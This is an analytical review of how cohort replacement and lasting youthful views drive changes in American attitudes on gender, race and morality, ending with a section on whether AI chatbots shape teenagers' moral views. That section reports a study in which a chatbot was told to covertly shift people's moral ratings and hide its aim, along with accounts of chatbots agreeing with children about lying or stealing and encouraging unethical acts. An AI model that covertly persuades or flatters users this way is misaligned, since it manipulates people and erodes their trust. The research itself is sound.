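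Davis had noticed an earlier flattening. On his three questions, the egalitarian share rose by 7 to 10 points per decade of birth among people born up to 1946. Among those born between 1946 and 1966, it rose by less than 2 points per decade on one question and fell slightly on the other two. This was partly a ceiling effect, since the earlier trend would have taken support among the youngest cohort above 90%. But Davis found almost the same flattening across the questions where support still had room to rise, so a ceiling cannot be the whole explanation. The date of the stall probably differs between the two analyses because the questions differ. Young adults had largely accepted a woman's right to earn money before they stopped differing over who should be the breadwinner.

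Cohort replacement keeps changing average attitudes for a time after new cohorts stop differing from the ones before them. Suppose that approval of some egalitarian view rises by one point with each year of birth until 1966 and is the same for everyone born later. Suppose also that the same number of people are born each year, that everyone enters the adult population at 20 and dies at 80, and that nobody changes their mind.

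| Year | Newcomers born in | People dying born in | Gap in approval | Yearly rise from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1966 | 1906 | 60 points | 1.0 points |
| 2006 | 1986 | 1926 | 40 points | 0.7 points |
| 2026 | 2006 | 1946 | 20 points | 0.3 points |
| 2046 | 2026 | 1966 | 0 points | 0 points |

Young adults stop becoming more egalitarian in 1986, but overall approval rises another 30 points over the next 60 years. Approval can keep rising because young adults who agree with their parents may still disagree with the much older people they replace. The rise slows gradually and stops only when the last people born before 1966 have died.

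Progress towards equality slowed markedly in the United States in the 1990s. In the example, replacement would still have added about 0.85 points a year in 1995, so if the national figure had stayed flat that year, approval within cohorts must have been falling by the same amount. So if national progress stalls soon after new cohorts stop becoming more egalitarian, some adults are becoming more traditional. Hout's data fit this. Within cohorts, egalitarian attitudes rose until the mid-1980s, stalled or retreated a little, then rose again to their highest levels in the last decade of his data, which end in 2018.

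*Changing attitudes about the impact of women's employment on families*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on Dutch opinion, cites work that links the American setback to the rise in very long working hours among men. Families in which the husband works such hours may find it hard to divide paid work and childcare equally, whatever they believe. The same study describes a long rise in egalitarian views in many countries, including the Netherlands, driven by education, women's employment and declining religiosity. The rise was slow in some periods and places, but not always at the same time as in the United States.

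### Young men and young women

Successive cohorts can also have the same average attitude while groups within them diverge. For example, if 60% of both men and women in an older cohort reject the male breadwinner idea, and 50% of men and 70% of women in a younger cohort do, both cohorts average 60% and the usual decomposition shows no difference. An analyst would find the change only by running the decomposition separately for men and women.

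This may be happening on cultural questions, where Cox and colleagues found the widest gap between the sexes in Generation Z. A gap can also widen when both sexes move in the same direction but women move faster, so a widening gap does not mean that young men have become traditional.

*Gender gaps in patience, risk-taking, trust, and prosociality* (Kotschy and Sunde, 2026) found the opposite pattern for other traits. In surveys of 460,000 people in more than 100 countries, the differences between men and women in patience, willingness to take risks, trust and concern for others were smaller in younger cohorts. The two findings are compatible, since a man and a woman can be equally patient and trusting and still disagree about feminism.

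Neither shows directly whether young men and women are diverging in their views of gender roles. To find out, researchers would need to ask young men and young women the same questions in each decade. A single survey of today's adults isn't enough, since a gap among the young might shrink as they age. In the panel evidence described earlier, most American adults' views on gender showed no lasting change over four years, which makes a lasting gap more plausible. But those interviews ended in 2014, before most of Generation Z reached adulthood.

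If the gap lasts, cohort replacement will spread it to older age groups. In the example, each new cohort would leave average opinion unchanged but increase the overall disagreement between men and women.

### Comparing the three subjects

The table shows the figures for race and gender beside those for same-sex relationships. The rows from Davis and Morgan show shares calculated from their estimates.

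| Subject | Period | Share due to replacement | Share within cohorts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of same-sex relationships | 1973–2018 | 37% | 58% | Kranjac and Wagmiller |
| Opposition to laws against interracial marriage, white adults | 1972–74 to 1987–89 | 75% | 25% | Davis |
| Five race questions, average | 1972–74 to 1987–89 | 47% | 53% | Davis |
| Prejudice, white adults | 2012–2018 | 21% | 79% | Morgan |
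| Opposition to compensatory policies, white adults | 2012–2018 | 5% | 95% | Morgan |
| Women's roles, three questions | 1972–74 to 1987–89 | 59% | 41% | Davis |

The first row adds up to 95% because the fitted line missed part of the rise. Cohort replacement contributed to the change in every row, but the shares can't be used to rank the subjects. They don't show that Americans are more willing to change their minds about race policy than about women's roles.

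As with same-sex relationships, the shares of change due to cohort replacement and to changed minds depend heavily on the period. The six years Morgan studied included a sudden shift on the left, so replacement accounts for only a small share, while the 15 years Davis studied included a conservative turn in the late 1970s that cancelled some of the liberal movement within cohorts.

The researchers also calculated the shares differently. Kranjac and Wagmiller measured change in percentage points, Davis used Yule's Q, and Morgan used standard deviations. Davis estimated replacement by subtracting change within cohorts from the total, so any error in the within-cohort estimate shifts the replacement estimate in the opposite direction. Morgan's replacement figure includes changes in the population's education, class and gender makeup, and it depends on the trends of 2006 to 2012 continuing.

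The survey questions may have changed in meaning. A trend is valid only if the questions measure the same thing each time, and *The adequacy of measures of gender roles attitudes* raises this problem for surveys of gender attitudes. In 1972, the country was divided over whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her. Someone who says yes today may be stating the obvious, and may still think that mothers of small children should stay at home.

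The same survey answers can yield very different shares for cohort replacement, depending on the method. In their study of eight countries, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey fit one model in which only birth cohort matters and another in which each cohort can also change over time. They divide the variance explained by the first model by the variance explained by the second, so a result near 1 means that change within cohorts adds little. In the earlier linear decomposition, replacement supplies 8 of 20 points, or 40%, when the mix of ages is steady. If adults' ages are spread evenly between 20 and 80, their measure is about 0.86 for the same data. The measure is higher because it also counts the differences between old and young people within each survey, which are large even when the national average is not moving.

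## Whether views formed in youth last

Cohort replacement changes a country's opinion permanently only if each generation keeps the views it held on reaching adulthood. The GSS panels are too short to show whether people keep those views, and they include nobody under 18. Researchers have studied when views settle and whether they last a lifetime by comparing age groups, examining events that reached everyone at once, and questioning people decades after a government tried to shape their outlook.

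### Three hypotheses

The oldest line of research is on how susceptible people are to attitude change at different ages. *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) tested two hypotheses. According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people are highly susceptible in late adolescence and early adulthood, then their susceptibility drops steeply and stays low for the rest of their lives. According to the increasing persistence hypothesis, people become gradually more resistant to change throughout life. A third idea, lifelong openness, is that people are about equally open to change at every age.

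Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern of stability, which researchers measure as the correlation between the same people's opinions at two dates. A stability of 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. The numbers in this table are invented to show the three patterns.

| Hypothesis | Age 20 | Age 35 | Age 50 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionable years | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
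| Increasing persistence | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Lifelong openness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Evidence that 20-year-olds change their views more than older people do counts against lifelong openness, but it fits both the impressionable years and increasing persistence hypotheses. To tell those two apart, researchers have to compare 35-year-olds with 65-year-olds. If people are impressionable only until their mid-twenties, there is little time to undo a shift that took place in youth, but if views become more persistent gradually with age, a 35-year-old's views are still fairly easy to change.

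### Stability in election panels

Krosnick and Alwin used three sets of interviews with American voters, conducted in 1956–1960, 1972–1976 and 1980. They had to separate real changes of opinion from careless answers, because an age group that answers carelessly will seem to change its opinions even if they stay the same.

Three interviews make this possible. Suppose that a share p of the variation in answers reflects real opinions and the rest is random error, and that real opinions at one interview and the next have a stability of s. The correlations between the answers are then:

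first and second interviews, or second and third = p × s

first and third interviews = p × s × s

Dividing the second line by the first gives s. Suppose that among people in their forties, answers from neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.72, and answers from the first and third at 0.648. Their stability, s, is 0.648 ÷ 0.72 = 0.9, and p is 0.72 ÷ 0.9 = 0.8. Suppose that among people in their seventies the correlations are 0.54 and 0.486. Their stability is also 0.9, but p is only 0.6. Their answers agree less from one interview to the next because they contain more error.

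Krosnick and Alwin's actual results resembled this example. Respondents aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers because of random error, not because they were more ready to change their views. Once the model allowed for this error, the youngest adults had less stable attitudes than the other groups, whose stability did not rise steadily with age. The results therefore supported the impressionable years hypothesis over the increasing persistence hypothesis.

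The longest of these panels ran for four years, so none followed people from youth to old age. The claim that susceptibility stays low for life rests on comparing people of different ages, who also belonged to different generations. Visser and Krosnick later objected that the methods of these studies allowed other explanations for the link between age and change. In their own experiments and surveys, middle-aged people were harder to persuade than either young adults or old people.

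Henry and Sears (2009) found a similar curve for symbolic racism, a set of attitudes much like the racial resentment described in the previous section. These attitudes had largely crystallised by voting age, meaning that people's answers had become stable and consistent with one another. They continued to firm up through adulthood and lost some coherence late in life. None of the three hypotheses predicts the whole curve, though the impressionable years hypothesis comes close if the sensitive period falls mostly before 18.

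### People over 60

Stability in this technical sense does not capture shifts that a whole group makes together. If every 65-year-old became 20 points more tolerant, the correlation between their old and new opinions would still be 1, because they would all have kept their places relative to one another. Sociologists studying whether older people change their views have therefore looked at averages.

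The University of Vermont's *Aging Liberally* describes a 2007 study in which Nicholas Danigelis, Melissa Hardy and Stephen Cutler compared how attitudes changed within cohorts at ages 18 to 39 and at 60 and over. They used responses from 46,510 people to 25 General Social Surveys between 1972 and 2004. The questions covered the roles of women and Black Americans, the civil liberties of groups such as atheists and gay people, and private matters such as the right to die. Both age groups changed, but the older group changed more, usually towards greater tolerance.

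Conner (2008) reports in *Old Dogs, New Opinions* that people over 60 became more tolerant of free speech for unpopular groups, while people under 40 became less so. Respondents over 60 were also nearly three times as likely as those under 40 to come to reject the idea that Black Americans' problems stem from personal failings, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Granny Goes Left* (2008). Both groups became more conservative about premarital sex and divorce. Cutler, Hardy and Danigelis (2018) added European data and found that the attitudes of older cohorts often change at a similar rate to those of younger ones.

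The Wilson Quarterly describes these shifts as people changing their minds, but the GSS shows only that views changed within cohorts, not that individuals changed theirs. Some of the shift among the old could come from deaths, because educated people live longer and tend to give more tolerant answers. But deaths are unlikely to explain changes this broad, some of which went in a conservative direction.

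The larger shift among older people also doesn't prove that they are more flexible than the young. If 80% approval became the national norm and every adult age group moved halfway to that figure, an older group that started at 20% would rise 30 points, while a younger group that started at 60% would rise 10. The two groups would be equally flexible, but the older one would have further to go. Americans over 60 did start out far more conservative than those under 40, and they were still more conservative at the end.

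These results and Krosnick and Alwin's can both be right, though the former seem to support lifelong openness and the latter seem to refute it. Adults of every age can change their views over time while keeping their positions relative to one another. Acceptance of same-sex relationships roughly followed this pattern, since every cohort moved while the gap in odds between successive birth years hardly changed. So a generation that grows up more approving than its elders may well remain so, but its level of approval may still rise or fall by tens of points.

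### Trust among Dutch teenagers and adults

If views settle in youth, a panel that begins in childhood should show them settling. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?* (2025) comes close to such a test for trust in politics and other institutions in the Netherlands. It uses two panels that ran from 2018 to 2022, one of adults and one of secondary school students followed from the age of 12.

The analysis applied the settled dispositions and active updating models to both groups. Teenagers' political trust was still updating, while adults' trust had settled, as the impressionable years hypothesis predicts.

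The Loop's *Is trust learned or earned?* reports more on the teenagers, whom the researchers interviewed four times between the ages of 12 and 16. Even the youngest ranked institutions in the order passed down by their culture, which places law and order institutions differently from representative ones such as parliament. So the students had acquired part of the structure of their trust before the first interview, and were still working out how much to trust institutions.

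The teenagers were last interviewed at 16, so comparing the two panels cannot show whether trust in parliament settles at, say, 17 or 30. Such trust is also not a moral view. It depends partly on how parliament behaves, and adults might revise it either more or less readily than a belief about abortion.

### Events that reach everybody

Young adults might change more than older ones simply because more happens to them. They leave home, start work and meet new people, while a typical 55-year-old's life is more settled. In *Opening “Openness to Change”*, Dinas separates this exposure from susceptibility, which is how much weight a person gives to a piece of news. He studied the Watergate scandal, holding exposure to it constant, and found that young adults still responded more, which supports the impressionable years hypothesis. He attributes this to young people having less political information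 already, so a new scandal affects their views more.

Keskintürk's *Generational Imprints* (2025) applied similar reasoning to the killing of George Floyd, a Black man, by a white police officer in Minneapolis in May 2020. Between 15 and 26 million Americans joined the protests that followed. Keskintürk tracked attitudes to the police among non-Hispanic white Americans. He thought the killing was more likely to shock them than to confirm what they already knew. A later version, *Generational Imprinting* (2026), adds interviews from 2024.

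The data come from three surveys. Nationscape surveyed about 6,250 people a week from mid-2019 to the end of 2020, which gave 312,954 white respondents. It recruited respondents online without random sampling, so it is better suited to dating a change than to measuring national opinion. The Cooperative Congressional Election Study surveyed over 40,000 white adults in each of 2016, 2020 and 2022. The American National Election Study (ANES) is much smaller, with 1,507 respondents, but interviewed the same people in 2016, 2020 and 2024.

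In Nationscape, unfavourable views of the police rose most among the youngest adults. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rose by 12 points at ages 18 to 24, 6 points at 25 to 34, 3 points at 35 to 49 and 2 points among people of 50 and over. Party made an even bigger difference. Among people aged 18 to 24, the average rose by 19 points for Democrats, 12 for independents and 1 for Republicans. The young Republicans became 7 points more critical at first and then moved back.

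Keskintürk compared younger and older people to see whether the shifts lasted. In Nationscape, young Democrats and independents kept their new views for the remaining half-year of the survey, while the smaller shifts among older people faded. In the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, which has a question on whether the police make people feel safe, the shift was about 11 points larger among people under 30 than among older people, and the difference was much the same two years later. In the ANES, young Democrats had moved 15 points further than older Democrats by late 2020, and the gap was still 11 points in 2024.

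About three-quarters of the extra shift among young Democrats lasted four years. Because the ANES had only 524 consistent Democrats of all ages, the true extra shift in 2024 could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20 points. The ANES is also too small to prove on its own that party mattered. Young Republicans had moved 8 points further than older ones in 2020 and 2 points further in 2024. Neither gap was statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the parties. The evidence that party mattered comes mainly from Nationscape, which had enough respondents to show it clearly.

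Keskintürk explains the results with two assumptions. People mostly accept their own side's interpretation of an event, and a new idea lasts longer in someone with few earlier ideas on the subject. A 19-year-old Democrat who has hardly thought about the police hears that the killing is part of a pattern, accepts it and keeps believing it. A 60-year-old Democrat hears the same thing, is moved for a few months and then returns to an opinion formed over decades. A 19-year-old Republican may be shocked for a while but soon hears a different account from their own party.

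He tested several other explanations. The results held when he matched young and old respondents by the news sources they used, and did not depend on the number of protests nearby. People who switched party might have distorted the comparison, but including those who left the Democrats changed the estimates by only about a tenth. The earlier version also found larger gaps between young and old among people who followed politics closely.

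He could not rule out the effects of the pandemic and the 2020 election on the young, and such a dramatic event may not be typical. He also writes that nobody will know for decades whether the shift lasts for life. The killing affected young adults' views even after news coverage faded, but it pushed them apart, so the age group's average change understates how much some of them changed. Young people's views can also move against the previous trend, as the recent Project Implicit data on sexuality suggest.

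### Governments and schools

Governments and campaigners have also deliberately tried to give young people particular views, whereas nobody planned the effects of Watergate or the Floyd protests. Three studies measured the results of these attempts.

The longest follow-up is of Germans who grew up under the Nazis. Between 1933 and 1945 the regime taught them anti-Semitism at school, in the Hitler Youth and through radio, print and film. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used the German General Social Survey, which asked representative samples about Jews in 1996 and 2006. One question, quoted in their summary *Taught to hate*, was whether Jews try to exploit their victim status for financial gain.

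At least half a century after their schooling, Germans who grew up under the Nazi regime were much more anti-Semitic than those born before or after them. The share of committed anti-Semites, who gave extreme answers across a set of questions, was two to three times as high among them as in the population overall. Their average views of Jews were also more negative.

A steady effect of ageing cannot explain this pattern, because people older than the Nazi-schooled generation were less prejudiced. Something about growing up in the 1930s and 1940s must account for most of it. That could be schooling, but the same children also lived through war, defeat and expulsion. Voigtländer and Voth found, however, that the increase in prejudice was greatest among people born in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914. This fits the idea that propaganda works best when it builds on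 existing prejudice. It is harder to explain by the war, which reached tolerant districts too.

Many people exposed to twelve years of Nazi propaganda were never convinced by it or later stopped believing it. Sokol (2015) reports that, across all generations surveyed, 17% of respondents thought Jews were to blame for their fate, 25% were uncomfortable with a Jew marrying into the family and 21% wanted to deny Jews equal rights. Even if people schooled under the Nazis gave these answers at twice those rates, at least half of them would have rejected each view. Some respondents may have hidden their opinions from the interviewer, so the true shares could be higher. The survey also cannot show how many people believed the propaganda in 1945 and later stopped.

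In China, the government that did the teaching remained in power. Between 2004 and 2010 it introduced new high school politics textbooks, which provinces adopted in different years. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed almost 2,000 students at Peking University and used these differences in timing for a difference-in-differences comparison. Students from the same province who had entered high school a year apart could have studied different books, and students from provinces that had not yet changed served as the comparison group.

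Officials had said that material in the new textbooks would change students' attitudes, and on many subjects it did. Students who used the books thought more highly of how China is governed, had different views about democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on behaviour was mixed. The students were all still at university, a few years after using the books, so the study does not show whether the effects last beyond youth. They were also among the country's most successful students, who may have learned the textbooks unusually well or been unusually able to see through them.

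The comparison measures only the change in average attitudes, so it cannot show what share of students rejected the message. The reform did not change some of the attitudes it targeted, so it did not produce uniform opinion.

The study with the cleanest design is *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (2022), an experiment by Diva Dhar, Tarun Jain and Seema Jayachandran in 314 government schools in the Indian state of Haryana. They randomly chose which schools would hold classroom discussions about gender equality for about two years. Because the choice was random, the difference between the two groups of students afterwards measures the programme's effect.

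The programme made attitudes more supportive of equality by 0.18 standard deviations. The economists also describe this as converting 16% of regressive attitudes, which means 84% remained after two years of discussion. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen student from a school with the programme would have a more egalitarian score than one from a school without it about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the programme had no effect.

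The effect had not faded when researchers questioned the students again two years after the programme ended. This suggests it may last, though the students were still young and most of them probably still lived with their families. Students also reported more equal behaviour, such as boys doing more housework. But some may have learned which answers the programme approved of, and the evidence from measures that did not rely on students' own reports was weak.

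These results are hard to compare because the studies measured different things. The strongest evidence of lasting influence comes from the most extreme programme, in Germany, where a totalitarian state controlled almost everything a child heard about Jews outside the home and the effect lasted for most of a lifetime. A modest programme in India had a modest effect that lasted at least two years. Neither programme won over everyone, even though the organisers could reach nearly every student in the classroom.

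### Fixed minds or unchanged surroundings

Most of these studies interpret stable views as evidence that people have become hard to change. Stable views could also mean that nothing has pushed them. Suppose a person's view each year is a mixture of last year's view and the prevailing view among the people and media around them:

this year's view = s × last year's view + (1 − s) × surrounding view

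A person with an s close to 1 changes their views slowly, and a person with a lower s adapts quickly. If both start at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and their surroundings are also at 60, both will stay there indefinitely. A panel survey would show no change in either person, and researchers could not tell from the answers which of them adapts quickly.

If the surrounding view falls to 30, someone with an s of 0.99 is still at 57 after ten years, while someone with an s of 0.8 is at 33. So a researcher can only learn how fixed people's views are by watching them when the view around them changes.

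Adults' surroundings usually do not change much, partly because people choose them. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied women at Bennington College in Vermont, many of whom came from conservative families and became more liberal at college. Most were still liberal decades later, and Newcomb found that those who kept their views tended to have husbands and friends who shared them. College may have shaped their later views more by influencing whom they married than by fixing their opinions.

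The settled answers in the GSS panels, and the stability that Krosnick and Alwin found after the mid-twenties, may also reflect stable circumstances rather than an inability to change. A 45-year-old who has the same spouse, job, church and newspaper as four years earlier is a poor test of whether a 45-year-old can change. Keskintürk studied adults whose lives did change, through marriage, parenthood or retirement, and found small effects. But retirement does not necessarily expose people to different moral views.

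Periods when the whole climate of opinion changed are more informative, but their results conflict. When the climate on gay rights changed in the 1990s, people in their sixties changed too, so their earlier stability did not mean their views were fixed. After George Floyd's death, older adults' views moved a little and then went back. One difference is that the climate on gay rights kept moving in the same direction for thirty years, whereas attention to policing soon faded. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who named race relations or police brutality among the country's most important problems fell steadily after its 2020 peak. Young Democrats still kept their new views, which suggests that a brief push can be enough for the young when older people need a long one. But their party and friends may have continued to reinforce those views.

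The Nazi generation is the hardest case for the view that surroundings explain everything. After 1945 its schools, newspapers and governments changed completely, and by 1996 West Germans had lived in a democracy for nearly half a century. If adults simply absorbed the prevailing view, this generation would have ended up no more prejudiced than the generations before and after it. But people who had grown up together still talked among themselves, so the public climate was not their only influence. The prejudice was also strongest in districts where it had been respectable before the Nazis came to power. It may have lasted there because people had learned it early, or because enough of their neighbours agreed with them.

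## How far AI shapes moral views in the formative years

Most American teenagers now use AI chatbots, and some ask them for personal advice. An argument with five premises concludes that if chatbots change a generation's moral views, nobody will be able to argue the change away:

1. AI strongly influences the moral views of people in their formative years.
2. It pushes a whole cohort in the same direction.
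3. Views formed in those years last.
4. Later persuasion cannot move them.
5. Later cohorts form their views under the influence of the same AI, or of the cohort it has already changed.

Therefore persuasion cannot undo the shift.

The first two premises imply that one cohort's moral views change. The third implies that cohort replacement can spread the change through the population, and the fourth that the cohort can't be won back. If the fifth were false, campaigners could ignore that cohort and win over the next one while it was young, and the shift would fade over several decades.

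The evidence on premise 3 is mixed (see the previous section), and the next section covers premises 4 and 5. But if AI has little influence on the young, or pushes them in different directions, there is no shift to undo.

### What teenagers use AI for

*Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives the newest nationally representative American figures. The institute belongs to the non-profit Common Sense Media, which surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Of the teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Those who had used it the day before had spent about an hour on it. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but 36% of 9-year-olds had used one.

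McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI*. They found that 64% used chatbots, about three in ten of them daily. About half of parents thought their teenager used them. Of all the teenagers, 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork, 47% for fun and about 20% for news. Fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

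Other surveys find more personal use. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Lure U.S. Teens With Fun, Romance and Hidden Dangers* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 3,500 teenagers, 60% of whom had tried chatbots. Of those users, 66% had asked for advice (about 40% of all the teenagers) and 49% had wanted emotional or mental health support (about 29%). Some of the gap between surveys comes from wording, since asking which phone to buy counts as asking for advice, but wording is unlikely to explain why one survey finds more than twice as much emotional use as the other.

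*Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 9-to-17-year-olds by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, which found that 29% had asked a chatbot for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic. If that figure covers only chatbot users, it equals 19% of everyone surveyed. So the share of young Americans who discuss personal matters with chatbots is probably between an eighth and two-fifths.

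Google surveyed more than 6,000 British teenagers and found that two thirds use AI tools at least a couple of times a week, mostly for creative projects and schoolwork (Rojas, 2026, *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents*).

None of these figures shows that AI has changed anyone's view of right and wrong. The closest is HealthDay's report that 19% of teenage users said a chatbot had encouraged them to act unethically or illegally. But that figure is self-reported, and the teenagers may have ignored the encouragement.

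Some evidence also casts doubt on how strong the influence is. In a survey of 1,017 teenagers, those who got stuck on schoolwork preferred to work it out themselves or ask a teacher, parent or friend before trying AI (Langreo and Baker, 2026, *How Teens Are Using AI*). In an earlier Common Sense Media survey, covered by CBS News, half of teenagers said they distrusted AI's advice. A typical teenager also spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment, so an hour with a chatbot competes with many other influences.

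The number of people exposed also limits the effect on a cohort. If AI influenced only the 12% who seek emotional support or advice from it, each would have to move by about 42 points to shift the cohort's average by 5. If it influenced the 54% who use it for schoolwork, each would have to move by about 9. So a large effect is more plausible if AI shapes views through ordinary use, such as research for an essay on the death penalty. But much ordinary use has no moral content. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 43% of teenagers had used a chatbot to solve maths problems.

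### An experiment with a persuasive chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot can change moral judgements when researchers instruct it to. They recruited 53 people, whose mean age was 22.8, through the University of Hong Kong.

Each participant read eight short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a man loudly telling his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four acts, one chatbot tried to change their rating. For the other four, another chatbot talked about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later,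 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

Each participant's first rating determined which way the chatbot tried to persuade them. If they rated an act above 5, the chatbot was instructed to bring up mitigating factors, such as the pressure on the person who did it. If they rated it below 5, the chatbot was to bring up aggravating factors, such as foreseeable harm. If they rated it exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing.

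| Conversation | First rating | Five minutes later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot shifted participants' ratings in the direction it argued for, and the shift lasted for two weeks. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that they did not notice the persuasion. That is a guess, because people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader. The effect on punishment was weak and inconsistent. Participants who came to see an act as less wrong did not want a significantly lighter punishment for it.

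The sample is small, especially for the stricter direction, and consists of healthy young people at one university. With no older group, the experiment cannot show whether the young are easier to influence. The comparison was with a chat about cats and dogs, not with a human discussion of the act, so a friend who raised the same points might have had the same effect.

Regression to the mean is a more serious problem. A single rating combines a person's usual judgement with the chance and mood of the moment. Suppose a woman would usually rate the manager's act at 6.5 but gives it an 8 one day. If researchers ask again two weeks later, her answer will probably be closer to 6.5, whatever she has been told. High ratings therefore tend to fall and low ratings to rise, which are also the directions in which the chatbot pushed.

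Teng and colleagues say they ruled this out. They took the acts discussed in the neutral conversations and grouped them by whether the first rating was above or below 5. They found that neither group's ratings changed over the five minutes, while the ratings that the chatbot tried to change did move. This is decent evidence of an immediate effect, although people can easily remember and repeat a number they gave five minutes earlier.

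The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly after neutral conversations, as regression to the mean predicts. The ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not change significantly, which Teng and colleagues interpret as persistence. But if the neutral ratings fell and the persuaded ones did not, the gap between them narrowed, so part of the drop that remained after two weeks would have happened without the chatbot. Their check compared the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but the relevant comparison is between the first and the third.

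Their overall measure of persuasion has a related flaw. When the chatbot had tried to persuade, they counted any change in the direction it argued for as positive, whether up or down. For neutral conversations, they counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so the two partly cancelled out. If somebody rates one act 8 and another 4, and two weeks later, without any persuasion, rates them 7.5 and 4.5, the average change is 3% by the neutral method and 9% by the persuasion method. The actual figures after two weeks were 3% for neutral conversations and 16% for persuasive ones, so regression to the mean could explain some of the difference. That difference was only just statistically significant after the researchers had excluded two outlying participants.

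Two weeks is also short compared with a lifetime. Teng and colleagues point out that conformity to other people's opinions usually wears off within about three days, and suggest AI's influence may last longer. But they are comparing different experiments on different subjects. In the panel evidence described earlier, most changes in Americans' answers over two to four years were temporary. Teng and colleagues call for follow-ups of months or years.

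They also chose acts that people in a pilot study had judged moderately immoral, so that ratings could move in either direction. The pilot participants were not very sure of these judgements, with average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. People's views of a rude husband they have just read about are probably easier to change than their views on abortion, on which Americans gave consistent answers in the panels.

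The experiment therefore supports a limited version of premise 1. A chatbot instructed to persuade can change young adults' ratings of unfamiliar cases for at least a few minutes, and probably to some extent for two weeks. Distrust of AI may not protect people much. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even though the researchers had warned them about the bias.

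### Whether AI pushes a cohort one way

AI could make people's views more alike without changing the average. Suppose half of a cohort rates some practice at 20 out of 100 and the other half at 80, for an average of 50. If AI pulls everyone halfway towards 50, the two groups end at 35 and 65, and the average is still 50. If it pulls everyone halfway towards 80, they end at 50 and 80, which is just as close together, but the average rises to 65. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment worked more like the first case, because it pushed harsh judges towards leniency and lenient ones towards harshness.

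The best reason to expect a common direction is that a few companies supply most of the chatbots. In the Thorn survey, 78% had used ChatGPT, 41% Gemini and 28% Meta AI. These must be shares of chatbot users, because only 67% of the young people had used any chatbot. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) argues that a few company-controlled systems could come to mediate a growing share of the stories and images from which people learn what kind of life is possible. It adds that chatbots exert this influence in private conversations. A slant across millions of these conversations is harder to notice than one in an advertisement or television show that anyone can discuss.

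Some evidence suggests that AI makes people's work more alike. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which people who wrote stories with AI became individually more creative, but their stories became more alike. In another experiment, people who used an AI image generator for ideas produced less varied designs than people who used Google Image Search or nothing. But people who write similar stories can still disagree on moral questions such as euthanasia. A more direct test would be to ask the main chatbots the same moral questions many times, in teenagers' words, and see whether the answers lean the same way.

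Fazelpour and Magnani describe exchanges with chatbots as personalised, so a devout teenager and an atheist who ask about abortion may get different answers. The cohort's average view would then move only if the answers leaned one way overall.

A chatbot that tends to agree with its users would reinforce the views they already have. In *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, Alzahrani and Sharma (2026) studied this and other risks in Saudi Arabia. They interviewed eight people aged 7 to 17, 13 parents and 10 teachers, and analysed posts on Reddit and X. Parents said children had asked chatbots whether it was fine to lie to their parents, steal money or delay prayers, and whether their mother deserved respect. The parents said the chatbot responded agreeably in most cases.

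If chatbots always agree, a religious child and a sceptical child will both become surer of their views, and their cohort will become more divided without its average changing. But agreement could shift the average if children's questions lean the same way. Children who ask whether they may do forbidden things, and are told yes, will all become more permissive.

The examples in the Saudi study are mixed. One parent said that ChatGPT had confirmed to her child that men are in charge of women, while a user on X said that it had called drinking water during the Ramadan fast permissible. Alzahrani and Sharma write that "western-centric" answers are reshaping young Saudis' understanding of family values. Their interviews cannot show that, because nobody measured the young people's views before and after they used AI. The researchers also recruited participants through personal contacts and word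 of mouth.

Still, the study raises the possibility that AI could widen the gap between generations more in some countries than in others, which American surveys would miss. ChatGPT is the most downloaded AI app in Saudi Arabia and the most widely used chatbot in the United States. If it gave teenagers in both countries the same answers on family and religion, young Saudis would probably move further from their parents' views than young Americans would.

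Competing chatbots could make people's moral views diverge if the chatbots differed in moral outlook. Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) reports that among American adults, men are more likely than women to use Gemini (29% against 20%), Grok (11% against 4%) and Claude (9% against 4%). If Grok were more conservative than the others, for example, it could widen the gap between men's and women's moral views. But 44% of men and 44% of women use ChatGPT, so for now much of the influence would come from the same chatbot.

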